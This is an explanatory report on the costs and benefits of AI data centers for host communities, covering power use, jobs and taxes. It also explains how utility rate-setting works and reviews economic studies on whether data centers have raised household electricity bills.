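# Do AI data centers pay off for the communities that supply their power and water?

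## What does a data center bring to a community, and what does it use?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have used them for decades to host websites, store files and rent out computing over the internet. An AI data center differs mainly in its chips, which train or run AI models and draw far more power in the same floor space. Some are hyperscale sites, owned by the cloud and AI companies that use them, and others are colocation sites, whose owners lease space to tenants.

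Proposals for new data centers have set off local fights in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from. Developers and many officials promise jobs and tax revenue. Opponents expect noise, strain on water supplies and higher electricity bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites a finding that roughly 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data center near them. The gains and the costs mostly fall in different places, though people on both sides often argue as if they fell in the same one. The host community, meaning the county or municipality where the data center stands, collects the property tax, while the cost of supplying the power is spread over a much larger area.

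### Size, cost and staff

Developers describe a data center by its power in megawatts (MW), the amount of electricity it can draw at one moment. Use over time comes in megawatt-hours (MWh), and "load" covers either measure. For a sense of scale, the average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2022, according to EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, a page from the federal Energy Information Administration. That works out to a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt running around the clock equals roughly 810 homes. The same arithmetic lies behind the comparison in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), where a new site of 100 to 1,000 MW equals 80,000 to 800,000 homes. (EPRI is a research institute that electric utilities largely fund.)

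Those figures assume a site that runs at full capacity, and few do. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers use only about half the grid capacity they have reserved, because operators keep spare equipment for failures and maintenance. At that rate, a site with a 100 MW connection uses as much power as 40,000 homes. New sites also take several years to fill up, and EPRI warns against using announced megawatts to forecast near-term peak demand.

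Data centers have quickly grown larger. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, used a commercial dataset of 5,105 campuses, some running and some only announced. Those that opened between 2010 and 2023 average 21 MW, and those with opening dates between 2024 and 2030 average about 100 MW. The fivefold increase is approximate because the dataset had power figures for only about half the campuses and the economists filled most of the gaps with state averages, but there is no doubt that sizes have increased. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, describe most older data centers as drawing 1 or 2 MW or less, while new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 MW.

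The largest sites use as much power as a large city. The city of San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 MW on average. The biggest site operating in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and believes four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW.

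Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that building a data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power. About $30 billion of that buys computing hardware, and the other $14 billion covers land, the building shell, construction labor, and electrical and cooling equipment. So when a company announces a multibillion-dollar investment in a county, about two-thirds of the money is likely to go to chip and server makers elsewhere.

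Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and operating a data center. Epoch AI estimates that cost at $8.5 billion a year for a typical 1-gigawatt site. It assumes that power costs 8.34 cents per kWh, that equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity, and that cooling and other overhead add 14 percent to electricity use. Electricity then costs about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total. A developer could therefore pay much more for power and still want to build, which matters when a utility or a state decides what to charge.

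By 2027, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Traditional data centers remove that heat with chilled air or chilled water. AI data centers do too, and they increasingly bring liquid coolant close to the chips. Some cooling designs consume a lot of water, so two sites with the same power rating can use very different amounts of local water.

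Very few people work in a data center once it is built. Industry representatives told JLARC, the audit commission of the Virginia legislature, that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months, with about 1,500 workers on site at its peak. Large AI campuses employ more people, but they too need more workers during construction than afterward. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta expects about 500 permanent workers at its Louisiana site, compared with roughly 5,000 during construction, and that Microsoft plans up to 600 in La Porte, Indiana, compared with 2,000 during construction.

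Estimates of permanent jobs at AI data centers vary widely. At one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, in Abilene, Texas, the developer's contract requires 57, according to Quartz, though the real number will probably be in the low hundreds. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, puts the typical operating staff of an AI site at more than 1,000. Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, which has a stake in the answer, and the figure describes sites "as operations begin, grow, and evolve over time."

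### The national share

Smith and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million MWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the national total. Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, use a figure of 4.5 percent and note that consumption had more than doubled in five years. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for only 15 to 25 percent of data center electricity use so far. Most of what people know about the effects of data centers therefore comes from ones that did work other than AI.

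EPRI projects from lists of projects that data centers will use between 9 and 17 percent of US electricity in 2030. Its low case counts most of the sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and its high case counts all of both groups plus 30 percent of early plans. The Berkeley researchers estimate 11.8 percent, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3, from shipments of chips and servers. The similar results from two such different methods are some reason to trust the range. Announcements alone would be a poor basis for a projection. If developers built every site in the dataset that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used, data centers would consume 2,086 TWh in 2030, more than three times the Berkeley estimate of 649 TWh.

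The 2030 total is uncertain because of how much power servers will draw, as well as how many chips will be installed. When Smith and colleagues cut forecast chip installations by 15 percent, the total fell by about 11 percent. When they assumed that servers answering users' requests work harder and draw more power while idle, it rose by more than 20 percent with the same equipment.

Data centers' estimated share of the coming growth in electricity demand depends on how much other uses are expected to grow. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) reports an International Energy Agency estimate of about half through 2030. The Berkeley figure is a third, because it uses a grid-reliability forecast in which factories, vehicles and buildings also add a great deal of demand.

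Data centers use a larger share of electricity in some states than they do nationally. They already consume more than 25 percent of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI expects that share to reach between 41 and 59 percent by 2030. Up to seven more states could pass 20 percent by then: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming.

### What a household pays for

A household's electricity bill is mostly its use multiplied by its rate, the price per kWh. The average residential rate in 2025 was 17.30 cents, according to EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*, so a home with average use paid about $156 a month. Industrial customers paid 8.62 cents. Delivering power to them costs less because they take it in bulk at high voltage, so a large customer's lower rate does not by itself show that households subsidize it.

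The rate covers three systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Power plants generate the electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and local distribution lines take it to homes and businesses. Generation is the largest part. The Electricity Forum's *U.S. Electricity and natural gas prices explained* gives an older federal split of 56 percent for generation, 13 percent for transmission and 31 percent for distribution, which would divide the $156 into about $87, $20 and $48. These amounts are rough. Utilities now spend more on distribution than on transmission and production, according to EIA's analysis, so distribution's share may well have grown.

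State commissions regulate distribution and the final rates that households pay, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission rates and wholesale sales, in which one company buys power to resell it. In June 2026, FERC opened an inquiry into whether regional grids divide the cost of upgrades fairly (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

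States differ most in how they regulate power generation. In a fully regulated state, one monopoly utility owns both the power plants and the wires. To recover the cost of a new plant, the utility files a rate case, a formal proceeding in which it documents what it spent and asks the state commission for rates that cover the cost plus an allowed profit. A large data center in these states affects households through the utility's building plans and the commission's rulings, usually after some years. It can lower rates as well as raise them, because a big new customer also helps pay for existing equipment.

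In a market state, the local utility runs the wires and buys power from competing generators, often through a regional grid operator. The largest operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions that set a capacity price, a payment to power plants for being available at peak demand. If forecasts of data center demand raise that price, household bills can rise before anyone has built a new plant, and the state commission has little power to stop it. High PJM capacity prices began to enter supply contracts in June 2025 and raised prices in Mid-Atlantic states, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm. The two systems overlap in places. For example, Virginia's largest utility owns power plants under state regulation and also belongs to PJM.

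### Which area bears which effect

One building therefore reaches several areas of very different size.

| Effect | Area it reaches | Who has most say |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, land use, construction traffic | Neighbors and the host community | Local zoning and permitting boards |
| Property tax | County, city and school district | Local governments, within state law |
| Sales tax on equipment | Mostly the state | State legislature |
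| Jobs | Commuting area, and further for construction | Developer and contractors |
| Network costs | The utility's whole territory | State commission, with FERC for transmission |
| Capacity costs | A multi-state grid region | Grid operator, under FERC's rules |

The top rows cover local effects. A hyperscale campus can become one of a county's largest taxpayers, as Brookings notes, though many local governments agree to forgo part of the tax. Local nuisances include noise, which Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list at 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centers, where residents often describe a continuous hum. In Abilene, average rents rose by $1,000 a month in one year as construction workers arrived, according to Quartz.

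Sales tax is mainly a state matter, and most states exempt data center equipment from it. Virginia also taxes data center electricity, at 1.1 cents per kWh from July 2026 to June 2028 (George Mason University, 2026). Host communities do receive some sales tax from construction crews' spending in shops and restaurants. Abilene's sales tax revenue in 2025 was 40 percent above its average for the previous four years.

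Data center jobs also go to workers from outside the county, especially now that developers are choosing sparsely populated areas. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that planned sites are in census tracts about one-fifth as densely populated as tracts with no data center. A sparsely populated county gains a lot from one big taxpayer but can't supply thousands of electricians and pipefitters. Even a large city may not have enough. The Beacon reported that the electricians' union in Kansas City brought in 1,200 traveling members at peak demand, in addition to about 3,700 local members.

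Data centers' electricity costs are spread beyond the counties that host them. Utilities generally set residential rates across a whole service territory, as New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) explains, so a family beside a data center pays the same rate as one at the far end of the territory. Capacity costs are spread over an even wider area. Households around Chicago share the PJM regional grid with Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster of data centers, and demand in one place can raise what people pay in the other.

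Sherman (2026), writing for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois ratepayer group, concludes that blocking a nearby data center will not by itself protect anyone's electricity bill. How far this holds depends on where the project goes next. If a county turns down a 500 MW site and the developer moves one county over, within the same utility's territory, households in the first county face the same rates as if the county had approved it, but without the property tax revenue. If the developer moves to another utility in the same grid region, those households avoid most of the effect on network costs but still share the regional capacity price. The project has no effect on their bills only if it leaves the region or nobody builds it.

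Most communities that accept a data center also do not bear a disproportionate share of its effect on bills. The exception is a community with its own small utility, such as a municipal system or a rural cooperative. The utility's territory may be hardly larger than the community, so a few thousand households could share the network costs of a customer that uses many times as much power as they do combined.

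## When does a large new customer lower other people's electricity bills?

Axios' *Data centers could cut your electric bill, Evergy says* (2025) reported a utility's claim that large customers could take on a bigger share of its costs and so ease the pressure on household bills. This can happen because of the way regulators set electricity rates, even though extra demand raises the price of most goods.

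### Average cost and added cost

A regulated rate is an average, which the regulator calculates by dividing the yearly cost of serving everyone by expected sales. *Low-Energy Friday*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes this as a division problem. According to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *What's next in the APS rate case* (2026), the yearly cost is the utility's operating expenses plus a return on its rate base, which is the value of its plants and lines after depreciation. Much of that total is fixed; for example, a substation costs the same to own whether it is busy or half idle.

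A new customer adds to both a utility's costs and its sales. If serving that customer costs less per MWh than the existing average, the average falls. This works best for the costs of power plants and transmission lines. CloudHQ, a data center developer, says in a memo that data centers of the current size almost always connect at transmission voltage, so they put little strain on neighborhood distribution lines but usually don't help pay for them.

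Watten and colleagues, who also estimate that data centers have slightly lowered household rates so far, derive the exact condition in an appendix. If the grid has spare capacity, the average price falls as long as it exceeds the running cost of one more MWh, which is mostly fuel. If the utility has to build, the condition is stricter:

**average price > marginal running cost + (1 + m) × net cost of new capacity**

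All costs are per MWh. The net cost of new capacity is what the utility pays to build and maintain it, minus the savings from running older, less efficient plants less often. The letter m stands for the reserve margin, the extra capacity that utilities keep in case plants fail or demand exceeds the forecast. With a margin of 15 percent, each new megawatt of demand requires 1.15 MW of capacity.

Watten and colleagues expect this condition to hold nearly everywhere. They use a running cost of about 4 cents per kWh, based on wholesale prices in the Northeast between 2014 and 2016. The average US retail rate was then 12 cents. A new gas plant used to add about 2 cents per kWh in fixed costs, but that figure is now 3.7 cents after including the reserve margin and a recent 60 percent rise in construction costs. Running and fixed costs together come to 7.7 cents, still well below the 12-cent retail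 rate.

The comparison is somewhat generous, because it includes a new power plant but no new transmission lines, and the running cost is a decade old. R Street reaches the opposite conclusion for PJM, where it says delivering one more megawatt now costs more than the average. The two disagree partly because R Street counts grid upgrades. The type of market also matters. A utility that owns its plants pays extra only for the extra power, but in a market state, as Watten and colleagues acknowledge, a large jump in demand can also raise the price of power from existing plants, so the added cost can far exceed that of the new plant.

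### A worked example

Suppose a utility sells 10 million MWh a year, with fixed costs of $800 million a year and running costs of $40 per MWh. Its total cost is $1.2 billion a year, an average of $120 per MWh, or 12 cents per kWh. A data center then asks for 2 million MWh a year, which is an average draw of about 228 MW. Data centers typically use half the capacity they reserve, so the site would need a connection of roughly 460 MW.

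| Case | Sales (million MWh) | Total yearly cost ($ million) | Average cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 10 | 1,200 | $120 |
| Data center arrives, no new fixed cost | 12 | 1,280 | $107 |
| Data center arrives, $160 million of new fixed cost | 12 | 1,440 | $120 |
| Data center arrives, $300 million of new fixed cost | 12 | 1,580 | $132 |
| $160 million of new fixed cost, half the load arrives | 11 | 1,400 | $127 |
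| $160 million of new fixed cost, no load arrives | 10 | 1,360 | $136 |

If the data center requires no new fixed costs, it adds only $80 million in running costs, and the existing $800 million in fixed costs is spread over 12 million MWh. If every customer's rate fell by the same amount, a home with average use would save about $144 a year. With $300 million in new fixed costs, the same home would pay about $126 more a year.

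At the old average price, the data center would pay $240 million a year, of which $80 million would cover running costs. The remaining $160 million is the break-even, the most that new equipment can cost each year without raising anyone's rate. If return, depreciation and taxes come to 10 percent of the purchase price each year, that is enough for about $1.6 billion of construction.

At the 3.7 cents that Watten and colleagues' figures imply, new gas capacity for this data center would cost about $74 million a year. The utility could then spend up to $86 million a year on lines and substations without raising the average. The $300 million case would therefore require very expensive equipment or a lot of new transmission.

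The best case for other customers depends on the utility having spare capacity when the new customer needs power. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, such as hot summer afternoons, and much of their equipment is underused for the rest of the year. A data center that runs around the clock uses this spare capacity, but it also adds to peak demand unless it can cut back during those few hours.

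Better use of the existing grid could save US consumers $110 to $170 billion over ten years, according to *The Untapped Grid* (2026) by the consulting firm Brattle. That is about 0.3 to 0.4 cents per kWh at current national sales, which is small compared with the average residential rate of 17.30 cents. Latitude Media's *Grid efficiency could save utility customers more than $110 billion* notes that the study looks only at load growth. Fuel prices and the replacement of old equipment could easily change rates by more than that.

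### Scarce equipment

A data center that would lower rates when equipment is cheap can raise them when equipment is scarce. Suppose the utility could have served it for $100 million a year in new fixed costs, cutting the average to $115. If equipment prices rise by 60 percent, as construction costs for gas plants recently did, those fixed costs become $160 million a year and other customers save nothing.

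Several kinds of power equipment are scarce now. Watten and colleagues cite backlogged orders for gas turbines, a shortage of transformers, tariffs on Chinese solar panels, and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. The Arizona utility APS says its transformers cost 49 to 90 percent more than when the state last set its rates. The shortages could last, because meeting forecast demand would require building power plants and transmission at more than six times the recent pace, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025).

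A temporary shortage doesn't have to raise other customers' rates. Watten and colleagues suggest that the utility could wait to connect the data center until prices fall, or charge it the higher cost during the shortage. Developers who want power quickly may well prefer to pay, because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center.

### Building ahead of demand

Power plants and transmission lines generally take longer to build than data centers, so a utility often has to commit money before its customer is ready. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, warn that this mismatch could shift costs to consumers. (Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centers, supported their paper.)

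Even a project that eventually lowers rates can raise them at first. In the version with $100 million of new fixed cost, the average price rises to $130 if the regulator lets the utility charge for the equipment a year before the data center opens. The next year it is still $122 if the data center runs at half its planned load, and it reaches $115 only at full load. Other customers then need more than two years at the lower price to recover the extra they paid in the first two years. If the site took five years to reach full load, they would wait much longer to come out ahead.

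Utilities can request rate increases before any data center has signed up. Duke Energy's Indiana utility asked for a $431 million increase for coal plants and grid upgrades when it had not signed an agreement with any large customer (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Indiana requests $431M rate hike for coal plants, grid upgrades*). Its director of rate administration said that rapid growth in large loads is expected to raise demand substantially. Coal plants and grid upgrades also serve existing customers, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole request to data centers. But if regulators approve the increase, existing customers will start paying it before they know whether the expected large customers will come.

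### Load that never comes

The most serious risk is that the utility builds equipment for a data center that never arrives or leaves early. Any unpaid cost of that equipment is called a stranded cost. In the example, if the utility spends $160 million a year and gets half the expected load, the average rises to $127. If it gets none, the average rises to $136, and a typical home pays about $173 more a year for unneeded equipment.

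Utilities have probably overestimated future load. They project 90 gigawatts (GW) of new data center load by 2030, while independent analysts project about 65 GW, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*, a summary of work by the consulting firm Grid Strategies. One likely reason is that technology companies reserve power at several sites when they intend to build at only one. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, also finds that forecasts tend to be too high. The explanation about duplicate requests doesn't depend on who paid for that study. If the example utility received the same fraction of its expected load (65/90), its average would be about $124.

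A data center can also open on schedule but buy less power than planned. Grid Strategies found that utilities assume new load will average 96 percent of its peak, which one of the firm's vice presidents called unrealistic. If average use is lower, the utility has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of the same equipment.

The risk to other customers is greater because plants and lines last for decades, while a data center may commit to a much shorter period. If a utility recovers $1.5 billion of construction in equal parts over 30 years and the data center leaves after 10, $1 billion is still unpaid. The remaining customers pay it unless another customer takes over the capacity, which is more likely where demand is growing, or regulators make shareholders absorb spending they judge imprudent. Some states have tried to limit the risk by requiring large new customers to pay minimum bills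 or sign long-term contracts.

### Why savings may not reach households

A fall in the utility's average cost lowers other customers' bills only if the data center pays more than the cost it adds. With $100 million of new fixed cost, the data center in the example adds $180 million to the utility's costs, or $90 for each MWh it buys, and the overall average falls from $120 to $115 per MWh. If the data center negotiates a rate of $70, it pays only $140 million. The other customers then have to cover the remaining $1.24 billion, and their average rises to $124. Their average would fall below $120 if the data center paid more than $90, even if it still paid less per MWh than they do.

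Customers can also miss out on savings because of how a utility sets its rates. In the opinion article *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) of Current Energy Group argues that some utilities lock in higher rates by combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures. Dividing the same costs by lower sales gives a higher rate per unit of electricity.

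Suppose the data center is already buying its 2 million MWh and the utility has added the $100 million of fixed cost. Based on current costs and sales, the rate should be $115 per MWh. If the utility instead includes the new fixed cost but uses the old sales of 10 million MWh and the running costs for those sales, the rate comes to $130. Households then pay more, even though the data center has lowered the average cost of supplying electricity. By selling 12 million MWh at $130, the utility collects $180 million more than its actual costs. It keeps the excess until the next rate case unless the regulator has a way to return it.

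A current rate case in Arizona shows how the problem can arise, but it doesn't show that the problem has occurred. APS based its request on its 2024 costs and sales, according to *Arizona Corporation Commission Could Saddle Ratepayers with 14% Rate Hikes*, a criticism of the case by the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, a campaign group. The main hearing did not begin until May 2026. In *Jacob Tetlow Direct Testimony 2025 Rate Case*, Tetlow (2025) argued for the utility that equipment added after 2024 should also count. Weather-adjusted sales were up about 9.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, partly because of chip factories, according to MarketBeat's *Pinnacle West Capital Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which covers APS's parent company.

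Counting the later equipment without the later sales would produce the mismatch that Burgess describes. But APS also proposed adjustments to its 2024 revenue (Hobbick, 2025, *Jessica Hobbick Direct Testimony 2025 Rate Case*), so its use of an old year does not by itself show that it ignored growth. Whether there is a mismatch depends on whether the regulator updates costs and sales to the same date.

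Regulators can choose to pass savings on to customers. In *Data Centers Start to Drive Residential Electricity Bills Down*, Steidler reports that Georgia's Public Service Commission approved a plan to lower the typical household's bill by about $50 a year, and credits investment that data centers made possible.

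## Have data centers raised household electricity rates so far?

American households paid 33 percent more per kWh in 2025 than in 2019, mostly because of general inflation. After inflation, the rise was 5.6 percent, according to LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a data compilation that the consulting firm Brattle prepared for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which updated it in July 2026. Data centers more than doubled their electricity use over about the same period, and many people assume that this raised household prices. The Trump administration says there is no connection. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said on television in February 2026 that data centers had not raised anyone's bill, according to Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*.

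Burgum and the critics who blame data centers for most of the increase in rates both overstate the evidence. Up to 2024, data centers probably changed the average household's rate by a few percent at most, and economists disagree about whether they raised or lowered it. The evidence that they raised rates is stronger for counties with their own small utility, and for the PJM region since 2025.

### The rise since 2019

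Inflation accounts for most of the increase in household electricity rates between 2019 and 2025. The average residential rate rose from about 13 cents per kWh to 17.30 cents. If it had only kept pace with inflation, it would have reached about 16.4 cents. The other 0.9 cents adds about $99 a year to the bill for a home with average use, out of a total increase of more than $460. Data centers could in principle have added more than $99 if something else lowered rates at the same time.

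Across all customers, rates rose 3 percent after inflation between 2019 and 2025, with nearly all of the increase coming in 2025, when they rose 2.6 percent, according to a summary of the LBNL data by the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). Real rates barely changed from 2019 to 2024, while data centers grew fast. Even in 2025, real rates were 6 percent lower than in 2010. Nearly all estimates of data centers' effect on rates use data that end in 2024 or earlier, so they miss the 2025 increase.

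Utilities' capital spending on local distribution wires rose by roughly 50 percent between 2019 and 2023, according to an estimate cited in Wiser (2025), the journal article that the LBNL compilation updates. Prices for fuel and purchased power also rose sharply in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and then eased. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) lists distribution spending and volatile gas prices among the main drivers of rates from 2021 to 2025, and attributes the volatility to extreme weather and growing exports of liquefied natural gas. Large data centers usually connect directly to transmission lines, so they can't have caused much of the distribution spending.

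Other causes are specific to individual states. In California, where real rates rose by more than 6 cents per kWh from 2019 to 2025, utilities spent heavily to prevent wildfires. Maine's real rates rose by more than 4 cents. Its customers paid in 2025 for repairs after the 2024 storms, credits to community solar subscribers and more expensive natural gas. In North Carolina, new federal tax credits for existing nuclear reactors lowered the cost of generation.

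National averages also don't show which households struggle to pay. Since 2019, electricity bills have stayed near their lowest recorded share of household income, but that share has risen since 2023, particularly for the poorest fifth of customers. One in three households with an income under $50,000 spends at least 5 percent of it on electricity. More increases are coming. Utilities requested $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, the most in decades, and between 2021 and 2025 regulators approved 64 percent of the dollars utilities requested.

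### States where demand grew

States where electricity demand grew tended to have smaller rate increases, and some of the largest increases came where demand shrank. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by a consulting firm, notes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found this pattern, except in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. If data centers were the main reason for higher rates, the largest increases should have come where demand grew most.

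Rivera Rivota and colleagues, who reviewed the research on load growth for Columbia University's energy policy center, report that rates fell in real terms in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada between 2019 and 2025. Data centers could use more than a fifth of the electricity in each of those states by 2030. Rates rose sharply in California, Maine and Maryland. Watten and colleagues note that household rates in Virginia, which has more data center capacity than any other state, rose by about the national average up to 2024.

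The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, compares the ten states with the most data centers to all the others. The average rate in 2025 was 14.46 cents per kWh in those ten and 14.39 cents in the rest, and the group concludes that data centers and high prices have no meaningful relationship. The comparison is too crude to support that conclusion, in part because other factors also affect rates. California is one of the ten, for example, and wildfires contributed heavily to its rates. Data centers could have raised or lowered rates by half a cent, and the two averages would not be enough to detect it.

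Comparing rates with total demand has a different problem, because rates also affect demand. Customers in California have installed about 20.5 GW of their own solar capacity, more than 40 percent of the peak load that the state's grid operator expected in summer 2026. These customers buy less from utilities, which then have to recover their fixed costs from fewer sales. But high rates also give customers a good reason to install solar panels, so some of the link between shrinking load and rising rates exists because high rates reduce load.

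Developers may also prefer to build in states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap. Those states would then have many data centers and small rate increases, even if every data center pushed rates up a little. EPRI says in its brief on the Watten study that this choice of location could mask a price increase.

### The highway study

Economists try to correct for developers' preference for states with cheap power by using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects where data centers go but affects electricity rates only through them. They use it to predict each place's data center capacity, then compare rates with predicted capacity instead of actual capacity. The prediction leaves out whatever developers knew about future power prices, so their preference no longer distorts the comparison.

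The method fails if the instrument is a poor predictor of data centers. Economists check this with the first-stage F statistic, and many treat a value below 10 as a warning. The method also fails if the instrument affects rates other than through data centers. No test can fully rule this out, so it is a matter of judgment.

Watten and colleagues use the miles of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state, because fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates and data centers need fiber. The 1947 planners did not choose routes with data centers or 2020 power prices in mind. Highways also attracted people and businesses, which can affect electricity rates, so the economists adjust for each state's population and GDP. Their data cover the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024, when developers added 21.3 GW of data center capacity.

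| What Watten and colleagues compare | Coefficient | Change in household rate if capacity doubles | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state with itself over time, no instrument | −0.003 | −0.2% | none |
| States in the same region, no instrument | −0.001 | −0.1% | none |
| States in the same region, highway instrument, 2015–2024 | −0.035 | −2.4% | 7.9 |
| States in the same region, highway instrument, 2019–2024 | −0.017 | −1.2% | 21.6 |
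| Changes from one year to the next, highway instrument | 0.000 | 0.0% | 96.9 |

Watten and colleagues prefer the estimate of −0.035, which they describe as a 3.5 percent fall in household rates for each doubling of data center capacity. The correct figure is about 2.4 percent (0.69 × 3.5), because their measure of capacity behaves like a natural logarithm, and doubling a number adds only 0.69 to its natural logarithm. At that rate, a home with average use saves about $45 a year instead of $65.

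They also write that data centers lowered the average customer's rate by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, which they calculate by multiplying average growth of 1.6 logarithmic units by the coefficient for all ten years. (They call this growth 160 percent, but 1.6 units is closer to a fivefold increase.) Using the coefficient for 2019 to 2024 would give a reduction of about 2.7 percent. That figure is also rough, because the analysis of the shorter period counts capacity from a different starting year.

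The remaining reduction is still statistically significant. The instrument is weak, with an F statistic of 7.9, but Watten and colleagues use a test that stays valid with weak instruments. It gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about a 1 to 8 percent reduction for a doubling. They get similar results when they leave out California or the year 2020, or adjust for new wind, solar, gas and battery capacity. It is much harder to know whether data centers caused the reduction.

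One reason for doubt is that using the instrument moved the estimate in an unexpected direction. If developers favor states with cheap electricity, a simple comparison makes data centers look better for rates than they are, and removing that bias should move the estimate toward a price increase. Instead, the estimate went from almost zero to a reduction more than ten times as large. Watten and colleagues speculate that this happened because developers want power quickly, and the utilities that can connect them quickly may be expensive. Another possibility is that states with long highway plans have lower rates for reasons unrelated to data centers.

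The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the method effectively compares so few states. A plan from 1947 is the same every year, so it can't help explain why one state's rates changed over time. Watten and colleagues therefore compare states within 16 regions. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each their own region, so they add almost nothing to the estimate. Virginia is compared only with North and South Carolina. In a group of three, the state with the most planned highway may also have the most land, the oldest power plants or a different kind of regulator, and adjusting for population and GDP doesn't account for these differences.

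The year-to-year estimate is zero, with a small margin of error. Watten and colleagues take this to mean that savings need time to appear, which is plausible because utilities are slow to build and to file rate cases. But the estimate would also be zero if data centers had no effect on rates.

The better argument for a real reduction is that utilities' costs tend to rise by a smaller percentage than demand. Watten and colleagues found this pattern at large investor-owned utilities, which make 69 percent of US retail electricity sales. They also found that when electricity sales to businesses in a state grew by 10 percent, the average household rate was about 1 percent lower. These are only correlations, and the businesses include shops and factories as well as data centers, but the findings are evidence against the idea that households have generally paid for business growth.

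The utilities that fund EPRI benefit when electricity demand grows, but the economists published the near-zero results alongside their preferred result, so readers can judge how much the findings depend on the choice of instrumental variable.

### Studies of counties

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, found the opposite effect. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. For example, if rates rose by 8 percent in counties with a data center and by 3 percent in the others over the same years, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points. Yue and Zeng found an increase of about 5 percent in counties where a utility's service area was local enough to isolate the effect.

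That figure covers all customers. According to E3's breakdown of the results for 2010 to 2024, prices rose 6.6 percent for industrial customers and 3.6 percent for residential and commercial ones. A 3.6 percent increase would cost a home with average use about $67 a year. The effect was weaker in other counties.

The 5 percent figure doesn't apply to most Americans, who live in counties that share a utility with many others, and Yue and Zeng warn against treating it as universal. They also had more trouble measuring the effect on electricity than the effects on jobs and wages. But the result is plausible for the places it covers, since a small utility has few other customers to share the cost of new equipment. The same data center could raise rates there but lower them at a utility with a million customers, so the findings of Yue and Zeng and those of Watten and colleagues could both be right.

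*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Developers pick counties with good infrastructure and expected growth, so a county that gets its first data center may have been about to change anyway. The utility in a fast-growing county may need new lines even without a data center, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute their cost to the data center.

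Alvarez and colleagues instead use a shift-share instrument, which multiplies a fixed local trait by growth elsewhere. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, used two traits: a county's distance from the long-distance fiber network and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. It multiplied these by growth in data center revenue in China and the rest of the world outside the United States. When the industry booms worldwide, a county close to fiber should gain more data centers than a remote one, whatever is happening to local power prices. Between 1995 and 2020, electricity prices rose more in counties with more data center growth, with a coefficient of 0.009.

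That result of 0.009 appears to be 0.9 cents per kWh, not 0.9 percent, although the paper labels the price variable as a percentage change. The average change across counties is 0.038, and electricity prices certainly rose by more than 3.8 percent in 25 years. A change in dollars fits better, because the average US price rose by nearly 4 cents per kWh, or $0.038.

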